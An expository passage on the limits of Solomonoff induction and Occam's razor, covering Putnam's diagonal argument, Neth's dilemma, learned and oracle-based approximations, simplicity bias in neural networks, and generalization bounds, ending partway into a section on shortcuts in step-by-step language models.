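This is compatible with a fixed limit on the difference between their total losses. In a simplified example, one forecaster always assigns probability 0.5 to a 1, and another always assigns it 0.6. The second gains 0.26 bits on the first whenever a 1 appears and loses 0.32 bits whenever a 0 appears. If the next bit is 0 whenever the second forecaster is ahead and 1 otherwise, their total losses stay within a third of a bit of each other forever, although their forecasts always differ by 0.1. Both forecasters assign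 probability zero to their losses staying this close forever.

The known exceptions for Solomonoff forecasters include sequences that look like ordinary coin tosses. A sequence is Martin-Löf random if it passes every statistical test of a certain computable kind. Equivalently, there is a constant c such that, for every n, the Solomonoff mixture gives the first n bits at most c times the probability that the source gives them. *On Semimeasures Predicting Martin-Loef Random Sequences* (Hutter and Muchnik, 2007) proves that, for some universal mixture and some Martin-Löf random sequence, the mixture's forecasts do not converge to the source's probabilities.

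Saarinen's thesis, *Limits of Solomonoff Induction* (2025), explains how to build a random sequence of fair coin tosses on which a universal mixture's forecasts need not settle at 1/2. The next bit is 0 if adding it keeps the mixture's probability for the first n bits at or below 2^(-n), and 1 otherwise. The sequence counts as random because the mixture never gains on a forecaster who treats every bit as a fair toss. Saarinen reports a later result by Lattimore and Hutter that every universal mixture fails on some random sequence of coin tosses. The thesis extends results of this kind to other computable sources whose probabilities for the next bit stay a fixed distance away from 0 and 1.

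Together, these exceptions have probability zero under the source, so a forecaster who believes that the source is computable can ignore them when betting. They matter to anyone who wants a guarantee for each individual sequence. The regret bound gives such a guarantee for total loss, but none exists for agreement.

### Putnam's diagonal argument

A more serious limit applies to forecasters that a computer can run. Hilary Putnam published the argument for this limit in 1963, as an objection to Rudolf Carnap's attempt to find a formal logic of induction.

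No computable forecaster can learn every computable sequence. Given any forecaster whose probabilities an algorithm can compute, we can build a sequence by choosing at each step a bit to which the forecaster gives a probability of one half or less. This sequence is computable because the forecaster is, but the forecaster has a log loss of at least one bit at every step and never learns the pattern.

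The resulting sequence may be very simple. Against a forecaster who always gives each bit a probability of one half, choosing 0 in every tie produces endless zeros. Against Laplace's rule, the same procedure produces 010101…. The first forecast is a tie, so the first bit is 0. The rule then gives another 0 a probability of 2/3, so the second bit is 1, which restores the tie. Laplace's rule uses only the counts of zeros and ones, so it cannot detect the alternation.

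A mixture that gives this sequence positive weight has bounded regret and would learn it, so a mixture over all computable predictors cannot itself be computable.

### Semimeasures and forecasts that exist only in the limit

No algorithm can list all the computable predictors and nothing else. Levin avoided this problem by adding predictors that may leave some probability unassigned. Some programs print a string x and then run forever without printing more. Their weight counts toward x but not toward x0 or x1, so the probabilities of x0 and x1 can add up to less than that of x. A function with such a gap is called a semimeasure. One can rescale the forecasts for 0 and 1 to add up to 1, or treat the missing probability as the chance that the sequence ends.

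Levin's class consists of all semimeasures that an algorithm can approximate from below with values that never decrease. An algorithm can list this class, and the mixture over it is also a member. Sterkenburg, in *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine*, concludes that the construction escapes Putnam's argument in one respect but not in another.

A forecast is a ratio, the probability of x1 divided by the probability of x, so its estimate can rise or fall as the estimates of both probabilities rise. Sterkenburg shows that no algorithm can approximate all the forecasts from below. If one could, we could build a sequence by adding ones until the algorithm's lower estimate for another 1 passes one half, then inserting a 0 and repeating the procedure. The estimate must eventually pass one half because an endless run of ones is computable. The resulting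 sequence is also computable, but the forecaster gives each inserted 0 a probability below one half, which contradicts its ability to learn computable sequences.

An algorithm can still produce estimates that converge to the correct forecast, but without any indication of how close they are. To make a prediction, someone must stop the calculation. If an algorithm decides when to stop, the resulting forecaster is computable, and Putnam's argument applies to it.

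### Neth's dilemma

Neth combines these results into a dilemma. Defenders answer the objection about the choice of language by appealing to convergence, and the objection about computability by appealing to approximations. They can't rely on both answers, because two computable approximations need not converge.

By Putnam's argument, each approximation gives probability zero to some computable sequence, and the other may give that sequence a positive probability. If it does, the condition of the Blackwell–Dubins theorem fails. Neth cites a result by Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart that one of the forecasters must then give a positive probability to polarization, in which the two move toward the greatest possible disagreement as they see the same data.

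In a simple example, forecaster A treats every bit as a fair coin toss, while forecaster B gives a weight of one half to fair tosses and one half to endless zeros. After ten zeros, B's odds for endless zeros are 1,024 to 1, a probability of about 0.999, while A still gives endless zeros a probability of zero. Each further zero widens the gap. At the start, B thought there was an even chance that the zeros would never stop and the gap would keep widening.

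One could require all acceptable approximations to give probability zero to the same events. Neth replies that they would then all rule out some of the same computable sequences in advance, whereas the Solomonoff prior was meant to rule out none.

Suppose two forecasters consider every program that produces each bit within a fixed time limit, and differ only in the weights they assign. They still converge with probability 1 under any source in that pool. But they give up the ability to learn patterns outside it, including sequences that someone builds by running the forecasters and choosing the less likely bit each time. Neth's argument therefore defeats the claim to universality, but forecasters who agree on a restricted set of hypotheses can still rely on convergence.

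Sterkenburg objects that the advice to approximate a Solomonoff prior has little content. For any computable forecaster, one can choose a universal machine and limits on program length and running time so that the forecaster counts as an approximation.

### Learned approximations

One can train a model to imitate a mixture instead of calculating it. To do this, one repeatedly draws a source from the prior and a sequence from that source, then trains the model to minimize its average log loss on the sequences. A model with the lowest possible average loss gives exactly the mixture's forecasts. Grau-Moya and colleagues proposed this in 2024 as a way to approximate the Solomonoff mixture with neural networks.

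Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, study the effect of slightly imperfect training. Let η be the model's average extra log loss over the mixture, in bits, on sequences drawn from the mixture. The extra squared prediction error, averaged over sources according to the prior, is at most a constant times η. But for a single source of weight w, it can be as large as a constant times η/w. Under the Solomonoff prior, w is about 2^(-K), where K is the description length of the source in bits, so the largest possible extra error doubles with each additional bit.

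Their proof puts the errors after strings that are too rare to affect the average loss much. Suppose the mixture gives a certain opening string a probability of 2^(-20), and one predictor accounts for nearly all of it. Suppose also that the model is changed to forecast one half for each of the 10,485 bits after this string. At most about one training sequence in a million reaches the changed forecasts, so they add no more than 0.01 bits to the average loss. But if that predictor describes the true source, the opening string is certain to occur, and the model's loss on those forecasts is 10,485 bits. The exact mixture's loss would be only about 20 bits over the whole sequence.

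Li and Teng prove that infinitely many computable sources allow errors of this order, so a good average score cannot rule out such errors for a particular rare source. They do not show that training usually produces these errors.

They also bound the error when sources occur at different rates than in training. If no source becomes more than C times as common as it was in training, the bound is of order log C + C × η. With η = 0.01, the second term is 0.1 for C = 10 but 100 for C = 10,000. They suggest adding synthetic training data for tasks that are rare in training but important in use.

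### A forecaster inside its own hypothesis class

Another response to Putnam's argument is to change what counts as computation by adding an oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions no algorithm can settle. An ordinary oracle does not help, because Putnam's argument also applies to machines that use one. Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, instead uses oracles that sometimes answer at random.

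A reflective oracle answers questions about whether a machine, which may itself consult the oracle, will output a 1 with probability greater than some threshold. It must answer correctly when the probability is above or below the threshold, but may answer at random when the two are equal. For example, a machine could ask whether its own probability of outputting a 1 is above one half, then output a 0 if the answer is "yes" and a 1 if it is "no". Always answering "yes" would be wrong because the machine would never output a 1, and always answering "no" would be wrong because it would always output a 1. If the oracle answers "yes" half the time, the machine outputs a 1 with probability exactly one half, so the oracle is allowed to answer at random.

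With such an oracle, the class of hypotheses contains a forecaster that gives every string at least a fixed fraction of the probability any member gives it. Putnam's rule of choosing the less likely bit is now also in the class, so the forecaster's loss can exceed the rule's by only a fixed number of bits. The forecaster loses at least one bit at every step, so the rule must also lose about one bit at nearly every step. This is possible only if the forecasts are almost always exactly one half, in which case the rule's choice depends on the oracle's random answers.

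Kusum uses this property to study partial rules. For example, every even-numbered bit might repeat the bit before it, while the odd-numbered bits follow no computable pattern. Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane had shown that an ordinary Solomonoff semimeasure can fail to learn this rule, although the rescaled version learns it. In their counterexample, the semimeasure's forecasts determine the odd-numbered bits.

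The forecaster with the reflective oracle does learn the rule. Kusum's proof compares it with a hypothesis that follows the rule on even bits and copies the forecaster's own probabilities on odd bits. The two have the same loss on odd bits, so the regret bound limits the forecaster's total loss on even bits. The comparison is possible because the class includes hypotheses that use the forecaster's probabilities. Kusum extends the result to rules that give probabilities, or only upper and lower limits on them.

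Kusum also proves that the forecaster is calibrated on every sequence. If it infinitely often gives a 1 a probability between 0.6 and 0.7, the proportion of ones on those occasions eventually comes arbitrarily close to that range, when forecasts near the ends of the range are given less weight. Two calibrated forecasters can still give different probabilities for the same bit. The proof also doesn't provide a forecaster that anyone can run, because an algorithm can at best approximate a reflective oracle in the limit.

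### Dominance or simplicity

The regret bound and the convergence theorem require only that each hypothesis has a positive weight. For each hypothesis, the mixture then gives every string at least a fixed fraction of the probability that the hypothesis gives it. This property is called dominance, and Sterkenburg argues that it, rather than a preference for simplicity, makes Solomonoff forecasts reliable.

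The usual argument for Occam's razor, as Sterkenburg sets it out in *Occam's data-compressor*, is that certain predictors prefer simplicity and are reliable in essentially every case, so predictors that prefer simplicity are reliable. These premises do not show that the preference causes the reliability. A mixture that gave a million-bit predictor a weight of 1/4 and "always 0" a weight of 2^(-1,000,000) would still converge to any source on its list with probability 1.

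Sterkenburg also points out that the Solomonoff priors have other definitions that give length no special role. Instead of fair coin tosses, one can feed a universal machine tosses that show a 1 with probability 0.9. Across all suitable universal machines, this yields exactly the same set of priors. With those tosses, a program of ten ones has a weight of 0.35, while a program of three zeros has 0.001.

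A defender of Occam can reply that the weights still matter because they determine how much a forecaster may lose while converging. If "always 0" has a weight of 2^(-1,000,000), the bound on the loss for endless zeros is a million bits, compared with 5 in Plain. A prior also cannot favor long predictors in general, since at most about a million predictors can have a weight of 2^(-20) or more.

Hutter has a stronger reply. Let w' be any other prior whose weights an algorithm can compute, or at least approximate from below. For every predictor f,

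K(f) ≤ −log2 w'(f) + K(w') + a constant,

where K(w') is the length of the shortest program for the prior itself. Weights of 2^(-K) therefore give a regret bound that is at most K(w') bits worse than the bound for w', plus the constant, for all predictors at once. If a 50-bit program specifies w', it can improve the bound for any predictor by only about 50 bits. A prior that favors one arbitrary million-bit predictor can do far better on that predictor, but specifying the prior takes about a million bits.

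This gives description length a role that dominance alone does not give it. But K still depends on the language, and the theorem applies equally to Plain and Flip. A margin of 50 bits is also far too wide to guarantee that "always 0" keeps its 7-bit lead in Plain.

Kelly (2005), in *Learning, Simplicity, Truth, and Misinformation*, describes the textbook defenses of Ockham's razor as wishful, circular or irrelevant. He argues instead that preferring simplicity minimizes how many times an inquirer must reverse an opinion before reaching the truth.

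Suppose the question is whether a 1 will ever appear. A forecaster who answers "no" until a 1 appears changes their mind at most once. One who starts with "yes" must switch to "no" after enough zeros, or they would be wrong forever if the zeros never ended, and a later 1 could then force a second change. This argument for starting with "no" does not depend on program lengths. But it does not determine what to predict for the eleventh bit, because a forecaster choosing only between "always 0" and "ten 0s, then 1s" changes their mind at most once, whichever they start with.

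## Unseen rows of a truth table, and what neural networks fill in

In many learning problems, the learner sees labeled examples rather than a growing sequence, and has to label the remaining inputs. The simplest case is a Boolean function, which takes a fixed number of inputs, each 0 or 1, and returns 0 or 1. Its truth table has one row for each combination of inputs, so a function of 7 inputs has 2^7 = 128 rows. The output in each row can be 0 or 1, so there are 2^128 possible functions, or about 3.4 × 10^38.

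Suppose a learner has seen 64 of the 128 rows. A function that matches them can have either output in each of the other 64 rows, so 2^64 functions, or about 1.8 × 10^19, match what the learner has seen. Each way of filling in the unseen rows corresponds to exactly one of these functions.

### No free lunch under a uniform prior

A uniform prior gives all 2^128 functions the same description length, 128 bits, so the functions that fit the data have equal weights. For any unseen row, we can pair each of these functions with the one that differs from it only in that row. Both fit the data, and one outputs 0 where the other outputs 1. The mixture therefore gives each answer a probability of one half.

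Seeing more rows does not help predict the rest. After 127 of the 128 rows, two functions still fit the data, and the predicted probability of a 1 in the last row is still one half, even if every row so far contained a 0.

The same pairing proves a no-free-lunch theorem. A learner's answer for an unseen row can depend only on the rows it has seen. Whichever answer it gives, half of the functions that fit those rows disagree with it. Averaged over all target functions, every learner is therefore wrong on half of the unseen rows. Schaffer and Wolpert published results of this kind in the 1990s.

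A learner that beats chance on some targets must therefore do worse than chance on others. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, point out that the increase in error on those others can be very small because complex functions are so numerous. At most 2^100 functions have descriptions of 100 bits or fewer, which is one function in 2^28. A learner that made no errors on these could have an error rate of 0.500000002 on the rest.

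### What a length-based prior predicts

Suppose a truth table has 128 rows, and the output is 0 in all 64 seen rows. In an illustrative language, "always 0" takes 5 bits, and "0 except in row r" takes 13 bits for each row r, because the description must specify one of the 128 rows. If these are the only predictors, those consistent with the data are "always 0" and the 64 functions whose exception is in an unseen row.

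"Always 0" has a weight of 2^(-5), and the 64 exceptions together have a weight of 64 × 2^(-13) = 2^(-7). After normalizing, "always 0" has a posterior probability of 0.8 and each exception has one of about 0.003. The mixture assigns a probability of 0.997 to a 0 in any given unseen row, compared with 0.5 under the uniform prior.

A full language also contains the function that is 0 in every seen row and 1 in every unseen one. If the 64 seen rows were chosen at random, a program for this function normally has to record which rows they were. That takes about 124 bits, so the function's weight is negligible. But if the learner saw the first 64 rows in the usual order, where the first input is always 0, the same function is "copy the first input", which also has a short program. The forecast for the other half of the table then depends on the lengths of two short programs, and the shorter one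 may be correct only on the rows seen so far.

### The free lunch of Lattimore and Hutter

Tor Lattimore and Marcus Hutter argued that the no-free-lunch theorem does not refute Occam's razor. Mingard and colleagues summarize them as claiming that a learner with the Solomonoff prior gets a free lunch on every target of interest, meaning every target that is not random. The theorem averages over all functions with equal weight, so functions with no short description make up nearly all of the average.

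The regret bound for mixtures shows how large the gain can be. Suppose the target has a 30-bit description, and a learner predicts the 128 rows one at a time, in any order, seeing the correct answer after each. Its total log loss is at most 30 bits, so it makes at most 30 errors, whereas guessing makes 64 on average. If the target's shortest description takes 128 bits, the bound is 128 errors, one for every row.

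Sterkenburg replied that the free lunch amounts to assuming that the target is computable. This assumption rules out some endless sequences but no truth tables, since a program can store all 128 outputs. For a truth table, the result therefore depends entirely on the description lengths, which can change with the language. If a translator takes 100 bits, a function that takes 30 bits in one language may take 130 in another, where the bound guarantees nothing.

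### Estimating the length of a truth table

No algorithm can compute the length of the shortest program for every string, so experiments use an estimate. Mingard and colleagues write a function's outputs as a string, in row order from 0000000 to 1111111, and count the distinct pieces needed to build it. This method is based on a 1976 paper by Abraham Lempel and Jacob Ziv.

To count the pieces, we cut the string into words from left to right. Each word continues as long as it repeats something that began earlier in the string, and ends with the first bit that breaks the repetition. The end of the string may cut off the last word.

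With 3 inputs, the table has 8 rows. The function "copy the third input" gives 01010101, which splits into 0, 1 and 010101. The third word runs to the end because each of its bits repeats the one two places before it. The parity function returns 1 if an odd number of inputs are 1. It gives 01101001, which splits into 0, 1, 10, 100 and 1.

For a string of length n, the estimated length K is log2 n times the number of words, averaged over a count from the left and a count from the right. The two counts are equal for both of these strings, so K is 3 × 3 = 9 for the copying function and 3 × 5 = 15 for parity. Strings of only zeros or only ones get K = log2 n, which is 7 for a table of 128 rows.

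The scale is rough, since parity's estimate of 15 is nearly twice the 8 bits needed to write out its outputs. Mingard and colleagues found estimates as high as 179 among random tables of 128 rows. They note that the method stretches the upper end of the scale, but are mostly interested in lower values.

A Lempel–Ziv estimate is also a choice of language. This language can copy an earlier passage but has no instruction for counting ones, so parity looks complicated in it. The order of the rows matters too. Suppose someone lists the rows with an even number of ones first, and otherwise keeps the usual order:

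| Function | Usual order | K | Even rows first | K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| copy the third input | 01010101 | 9 | 01101001 | 15 |
| parity | 01101001 | 15 | 00001111 | 9 |

The two functions swap lengths, just as "always 0" and "ten 0s, then 1s" did between Plain and Flip.

Mingard and colleagues answer that a much more complex ordering would not capture the true complexity of the data, because specifying the ordering takes extra bits. This rules out an arbitrary shuffle of the 128 rows. It is a weaker argument against "even rows first", which takes only a few words to specify. Someone who started with that order would also need extra words to specify the usual one.

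They have better evidence that the choice of complexity measure matters little among those in common use. For Boolean functions, Lempel–Ziv estimates correlate well with the number of operations in a short logical formula for the function, and with how often changing one input changes the output. They knew of no such comparison for image data.

### Networks with random parameters

A neural network computes its output from its inputs using many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training adjusts them until the outputs match the examples. Modern networks often have far more parameters than examples, and they can represent a huge number of functions that fit the examples. Even so, they usually predict new examples well.

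To find out why, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) first examined untrained networks in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*. Their main network had 7 inputs and 10 layers of 40 units, large enough to represent every Boolean function of 7 inputs. They drew all the parameters at random, recorded the outputs for the 128 rows, and repeated this 100 million times. The probability P(f) that a draw produces function f is a prior over functions. Valle-Pérez and colleagues had reported in 2019 that such priors strongly favor simple functions.

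With ordinary settings, the probability P(f) that the network produces a function f falls roughly as 2^(-K), where K is the Lempel–Ziv estimate of f's complexity. The number of functions with a given K grows roughly as 2^K, so the two factors cancel and the network is about as likely to produce a function with a low K as one with a high K. Under a uniform prior, almost every draw would give a function with K near the maximum.

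The ranking of functions by probability shows the same pattern. In the ordinary network, the r-th most probable function has a probability close to 1/(89r), so the most common one appears in about 1 percent of draws. Under a uniform prior, it would appear once in 3.4 × 10^38 draws. Weights of 2^(-K) would produce a curve of this shape, because if about r functions are at least as simple as f, then K is about log2 r, and 2^(-K) is about 1/r.

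But the estimate gives only an approximate upper limit on a function's probability. In experiments with 5 inputs, Mingard and colleagues examined the strings 0011 and 1001, each repeated eight times. The first copies the fourth input, and the second returns 1 when the last two inputs are equal. The formula gives both a K of 20. At a probability of exactly 2^(-20), the second function would be expected about 95 times in 100 million draws, but it never appeared. The network's description language therefore differs from Lempel and Ziv's, and comparisons between inputs appear to have longer descriptions in it.

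The networks also had trouble with parity. After training on 16 of the 32 rows, they did worse than chance on the other 16, as the no-free-lunch theorem requires for some targets. With 7 inputs and 100 training rows, they learned both parity and the comparison function.

### Weakening the bias

Earlier studies had found the same preference for simplicity but could not change it much, so some other property of the networks might have explained their success. Mingard and colleagues weakened the preference in networks whose units apply the tanh function, an S-shaped curve. They drew the weights from a normal distribution with a mean of zero and raised its standard deviation from 1 to 8. This made the networks chaotic, meaning that similar inputs tend to give unrelated outputs. In the limit of infinitely wide and deep networks and very large weights, all functions become equally probable, as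 under the uniform prior.

At a standard deviation of 8, the prior is still far from uniform. The simplest functions are each an estimated 10^25 or so times as probable as the average function. But the average probability is only 3 × 10^(-39), so even the simplest functions each have a probability of about 3 × 10^(-14), and nearly all draws give complex functions.

A small change in the exponent can make long functions more probable in total than short ones. If there are 2^K functions of each length K, and each has weight 2^(-K), all lengths are equally probable. If the weight is 2^(-0.9K) instead, the total for each length is proportional to 2^(0.1K), and functions of length 120 are together 1,024 times as probable as functions of length 20.

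For each of many target functions, the researchers then chose 64 rows at random, trained a network until it got all of them right, and tested it on the other 64. They did this 1,000 times per target with different starting parameters.

- On simple targets, the networks with the weaker bias made significantly more errors than the ordinary ones.
- The gap narrowed as the targets became more complex, and on very complex targets both did poorly.
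- A learner that chose uniformly among all functions matching the 64 rows did no better than chance on any target.

The ordinary network usually learned a function simpler than the target, while the chaotic network usually learned a more complex one. In a related test with 100 training rows and 10,000 samples, K was at most about 70 for every function the ordinary network produced and at least about 70 for every function the chaotic network produced.

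That test also capped the complexity of the functions. With 100 rows known, only 2^28 functions fit them, or about 268 million, which is few enough to check them all. Choosing uniformly among the functions that didn't exceed the cap gave the lowest error when the cap equaled the target's complexity, and the error grew roughly in proportion as the cap rose. The ordinary network's error hardly changed, because the network rarely learned complex functions even when the cap allowed them.

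Changing the starting weights could also affect training, so the comparison alone does not prove that the prior is responsible. The authors therefore tried to predict the outcome of training from the prior. A function that is wrong in one of the 128 rows matches the correct outputs on a random half of the table with probability 1/2, and one that is wrong in eight rows does so with probability 0.003. They approximated this probability by (1 − ε)^m, where ε is the function's error rate and m is the number of training rows. They multiplied it by the prior probability of each level of complexity, using only the few most accurate functions at each level.

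This calculation uses no information about the training method, yet it reproduced the main differences between the two networks across several targets and training set sizes. This is good evidence that the prior, rather than the training method, accounts for most of the effect in this small system.

The evidence from images is less direct. The systems are too large for the calculation that worked on truth tables, and complexity had to be measured differently, by how often an input has a close neighbor with a different label. Networks were trained on 1,000 handwritten digits from the MNIST collection and on 5,000 photographs from the CIFAR-10 collection. Larger starting weights and more layers again led to more errors on new images. Replacing 25 or 50 percent of the digit labels with random ones made the target more complex and narrowed the gap between the networks.

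### Simple in which language?

Sterkenburg calls these findings interesting and possibly significant but objects to the connection with Solomonoff induction. Any computable predictor favors short descriptions in some code, because every prior defines a set of description lengths. Under the code defined by its own prior, the chaotic network is as biased toward "simple" functions as the ordinary one is.

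This would make the result empty if the authors had derived their code from the network, but the Lempel–Ziv method existed decades earlier, so the match is a real discovery about these networks. It concerns only one family of compression methods, however, and Sterkenburg sees little use, or even meaning, in treating it as an approximation to a universal preference for simplicity. He considers the match a starting point for asking which data suit this bias.

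Young and Witbrock (2024) make a bolder proposal of the kind Sterkenburg has in mind. In *Transformers As Approximations of Solomonoff Induction*, they hypothesize that transformers, the networks behind large language models, approximate Solomonoff induction better than any other existing method. They report no experiments of their own, and the evidence they collect is mixed. When Grau-Moya and colleagues trained networks on the outputs of random programs, transformers often did best on sequences up to the training length but often did worst on longer ones. Young and Witbrock therefore also consider whether transformers behave more like a mixture of simpler machines with limited memory.

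### Does simplicity explain why networks generalize?

Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) raise a different objection in *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*. Classical learning theory has theorems that justify a preference for simplicity, but they concern the simplicity of a whole class of functions, not of the individual functions in it. If the class is limited enough, a function in it that fits the training data will probably do about as well on new data from the same source.

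Mingard and colleagues make the same distinction and give an example. Suppose a learner knows that exactly 32 of the 128 rows contain a 1. This cuts the number of possible functions from 2^128 to about 2^100, and most of those that remain have no description much shorter than 100 bits. If the 64 seen rows contain 16 ones, the unseen rows must contain the other 16. A uniform prior over the remaining functions then gives each unseen row a 3/4 probability of being 0, so the learner beats chance without preferring simple functions.

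The classical theorems do not cover modern networks because these networks can learn too large a class of functions. In 2017, Zhang and colleagues trained networks on images with random labels, and the networks still fit nearly all the labels. We therefore cannot tell from a good fit alone that a network has found a real pattern. Many researchers conclude that networks succeed because they learn the simplest function that fits.

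According to Sterkenburg and colleagues, no known theorem links the simplicity of an individual function to success on new data the way the classical theorems do for classes of functions. The error bound for the shortest-fit rule holds for any code lengths fixed in advance, even if the code gives a random table one bit, so it does not provide this link. The bound is small only if functions that are short in the chosen code happen to fit the data. In their view, the word "simplicity" therefore makes a substantial assumption about the data look like a familiar rule of method.

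### The reply from the networks' side

Mingard and colleagues accept much of this. In their 2023 version, they state that any justification of Occam's razor must rest on prior knowledge that narrows the hypotheses. They add that knowing nothing at all about one's data would be "an extremely odd state of affairs". Someone who expects the target to be less complex than a random table already has a reason to favor short descriptions. In an ideal code, each bit removed from the maximum description length halves the number of functions to consider.

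Ard Louis, a co-author, also discussed the wider debate in a 2025 paper with Keinath-Esmail, *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms*. It responds to Herrmann, who argued in 2020 that a change of encoding can make a short hypothesis long. Sterkenburg suggests that the references to Solomonoff induction in work on neural networks may be only "decorative prose", a phrase taken from their paper. If so, removing the references would not affect the experiments, because the prior, the training results and the agreement between them do not depend on Solomonoff's theory.

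The paper tries to explain why networks with so many parameters generalize at all, not why one design does better than another. According to the paper, much of the recent progress in large models such as GPT-4 probably comes from other biases, which arise during training.

We still need to explain why real data should suit a bias toward short Lempel–Ziv descriptions. Mingard and colleagues suggest that neural networks succeed across many scientific problems because of something deep about the structure of nature. Sterkenburg and colleagues reply that this reverses the explanation. They argue that the networks' success may be evidence that the world is simple, but that asserting such simplicity in general does little to explain the success.

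They also discuss, without endorsing, two narrower answers. People may collect and organize data in ways that leave simple patterns in them, or particular kinds of data may have structure that networks are good at finding. Batterman and Woodward, for example, argue that networks succeed because they can exploit statistical regularities characteristic of photographs. Such answers can also predict failures. Teney and colleagues found that a common type of network has a nearly ideal bias for classifying images but a poor one for data in tables.

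## Rules that must hold beyond the training range

The training rows in the truth-table experiments were a random sample of the whole table. In many other problems, the learner sees only short or easy cases and must later handle longer or harder ones. The earlier error bound for the shortest-fit rule does not cover these later cases, and the shortest rule that fits the data can be wrong on every one of them.

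### A bound for new cases from the same source

The bound applies when the n training examples and any new ones come independently from one distribution, and some rule of finite length gives all the correct answers. With probability at least 1 − δ, the chosen predictor, of length L, has an error rate on new examples of at most

(L × ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / n.

Yang and colleagues' proof starts with a single predictor whose error rate is p. This predictor gets all n examples right with probability (1 − p)^n, which is at most e^(-np). Each predictor has a threshold, given by the formula above for its length L. A predictor whose error rate exceeds its threshold gets all the examples right with probability at most δ × 2^(-L). By the Kraft inequality, these probabilities add up to at most δ over all predictors. So with probability at least 1 − δ, every predictor that fits the examples, including the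 one the learner picks, has an error rate within its threshold.

The correct rule also fits the examples, so the learner never picks a longer rule. The bound therefore still holds if L is the length of the correct rule.

In the earlier example of 100 bits, 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the bound is (69.3 + 3.0)/10,000, or about 0.7 percent. A particular 100-bit predictor with an error rate above this bound has a chance of less than 4 × 10^(-32) of fitting all the examples. There are at most 2^100 such predictors, or about 1.3 × 10^30, so the chance that any of them fits all the examples is at most 0.05.

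Most of the bound comes from the rule's length. Raising the confidence from 95 to 99.9 percent increases the bound only from 0.72 to 0.76 percent, while using a 200-bit rule nearly doubles it. Broadening the language has little effect. If all predictors have equal weight, making the class a million times larger adds about 20 bits to each length, which raises the bound by 0.14 percentage points.

The codeword lengths must be fixed before anyone sees the examples. Otherwise, as with the rigged languages described earlier, a table that stores all 10,000 answers and answers at random on all other inputs could get a one-bit codeword. The formula would then give an error rate of 0.04 percent, even if the table were wrong on half of all new inputs.

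### A means-ends argument for simplicity

The bound holds for any code fixed in advance, so it does not imply that short rules are more likely to be true. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor*, therefore defends the preference for simplicity as a means of guaranteeing that a predictor's error rate on the training data is close to its true error rate, and that the learner picks a predictor nearly as good as the best one available.

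Simplicity here is a property of a whole class of rules, as in the classical theorems mentioned earlier. The VC dimension measures this simplicity. It is the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. For example, the class of rules that label a number 1 if it is above some cutoff and 0 otherwise has a VC dimension of 1, because these rules can give a single number either label but cannot label the smaller of two numbers 1 and the larger 0.

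A central theorem of learning theory is that training error is a reliable guide to true error, for all predictors in a class at once and under any distribution, exactly when the class has finite VC dimension. A learner with a richer collection of predictors can divide it into a sequence of such classes and add a penalty to the training error that grows with the VC dimension. The learner then accepts a somewhat worse fit in return for a simpler class.

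The philosopher John Norton objects that simplicity merely stands in for facts about the subject under study. He thinks a preference for simple curves works only if the processes behind the data happen to produce curves that count as simple. Sterkenburg accepts that the guarantees are stronger when an early class in the sequence contains a good predictor, but argues that ordering the classes is worthwhile even for someone who doubts that one does. In one of his examples, 100 nested classes have VC dimensions from 1 to 100. If the best predictor is in class 25, the bound on the learner's extra error is about half what it would be without the ordering. If the best predictor is in class 100, the bound is about 2 percent larger. In that case, a high training error or a choice from a late class would also be a sign that the researcher should start again with different classes.

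This is a good reason to fix some ordering in advance, but it does not favor description length in particular. If each class contains a single predictor, all the VC dimensions are equal and the penalties depend only on the weights, which can be 2^(-L) in any language, including Flip. Sterkenburg also admits a small gap in the argument, since he has no proof that every method with these guarantees must trade fit for simplicity. Above all, the argument depends on the training data and all future cases coming from a single, stable distribution.

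### Cases the distribution leaves out

An error rate counts each mistake in proportion to how often the input occurs, so mistakes on inputs that never occur count for nothing. If a predictor makes no errors, reversing its answers on all such inputs leaves its error rate at zero. More examples bring the bound on the error rate closer to zero but provide no information about those inputs. Rare inputs are only slightly better protected, because a bound of 0.7 percent allows a predictor to be wrong on every input in a group that makes up 0.7 percent of cases.

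Yang and colleagues illustrate this with strings that consist of some zeros followed by the same number of ones. The training data contain every string of up to four bits, correctly labeled, and only 01 and 0011 are positive. One rule that fits these data accepts any string of zeros followed by equally many ones. Another is a list of the two positive strings and accepts nothing else. The list can easily be the shorter rule, but it rejects 000111 and every longer string of the right form.

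If the list takes 20 bits and the general rule takes 30, the shortest-fit rule picks the list. A mixture of the two favors the list by 1,024 to 1, so it gives 000111 a probability of about 0.001 of being positive. If someone then reveals that the correct label is positive, the mixture incurs a log loss of about 10 bits and has only the general rule left.

Longer training strings help here because the list has to grow. Written out bit by bit, the positive strings of up to 4 bits take 6 bits in total, those of up to 6 bits take 12, and those of up to 8 bits take 20. If the rest of the list program takes 14 bits, the whole program takes 20, 26 and then 34 bits. The general rule takes 30 bits, so it becomes the shorter program once the training strings reach 8 bits.

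*Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization* (2025) proves a general version of this. Any two functions within a given complexity limit differ on some input, so there is an input length N by which every pair has differed. A learner that sees all inputs up to length N and picks the simplest function that fits will be right on inputs of every length. With only shorter inputs, at least two of the functions fit the data, and no algorithm can be sure of choosing correctly.

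Under the theorem, data up to length N is enough, but N can be impossible to calculate. If an algorithm could find N for a universal language, it could compare two programs on inputs up to that length and so decide whether they agree on every input, which is impossible in general.

In the second example from Yang and colleagues, larger training inputs do not help. The inputs are graphs, meaning sets of points joined by lines, with two points marked. The marked points lie on opposite sides of a single ring in the positive examples and on two separate rings in the negative ones. The intended rule checks that the distance between the marked points is exactly half the length of the ring, but a rule that checks only whether they are connected also fits every example and is usually simpler. That rule wrongly accepts a ring of twelve points where the marked ones are two steps apart. It would still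 fit larger examples of the same two kinds, and it would not get any longer.

### When a shortcut is shorter than the rule

Yang and colleagues define a shortcut as a predictor that fits all the training data and is shorter than the intended rule. They study shortcuts in language models that solve a problem in steps. In ordinary chain-of-thought reasoning, the model writes every step into one text and reads all of it before each new step. A recursive model works on each subproblem in a separate text and passes only the answer back.

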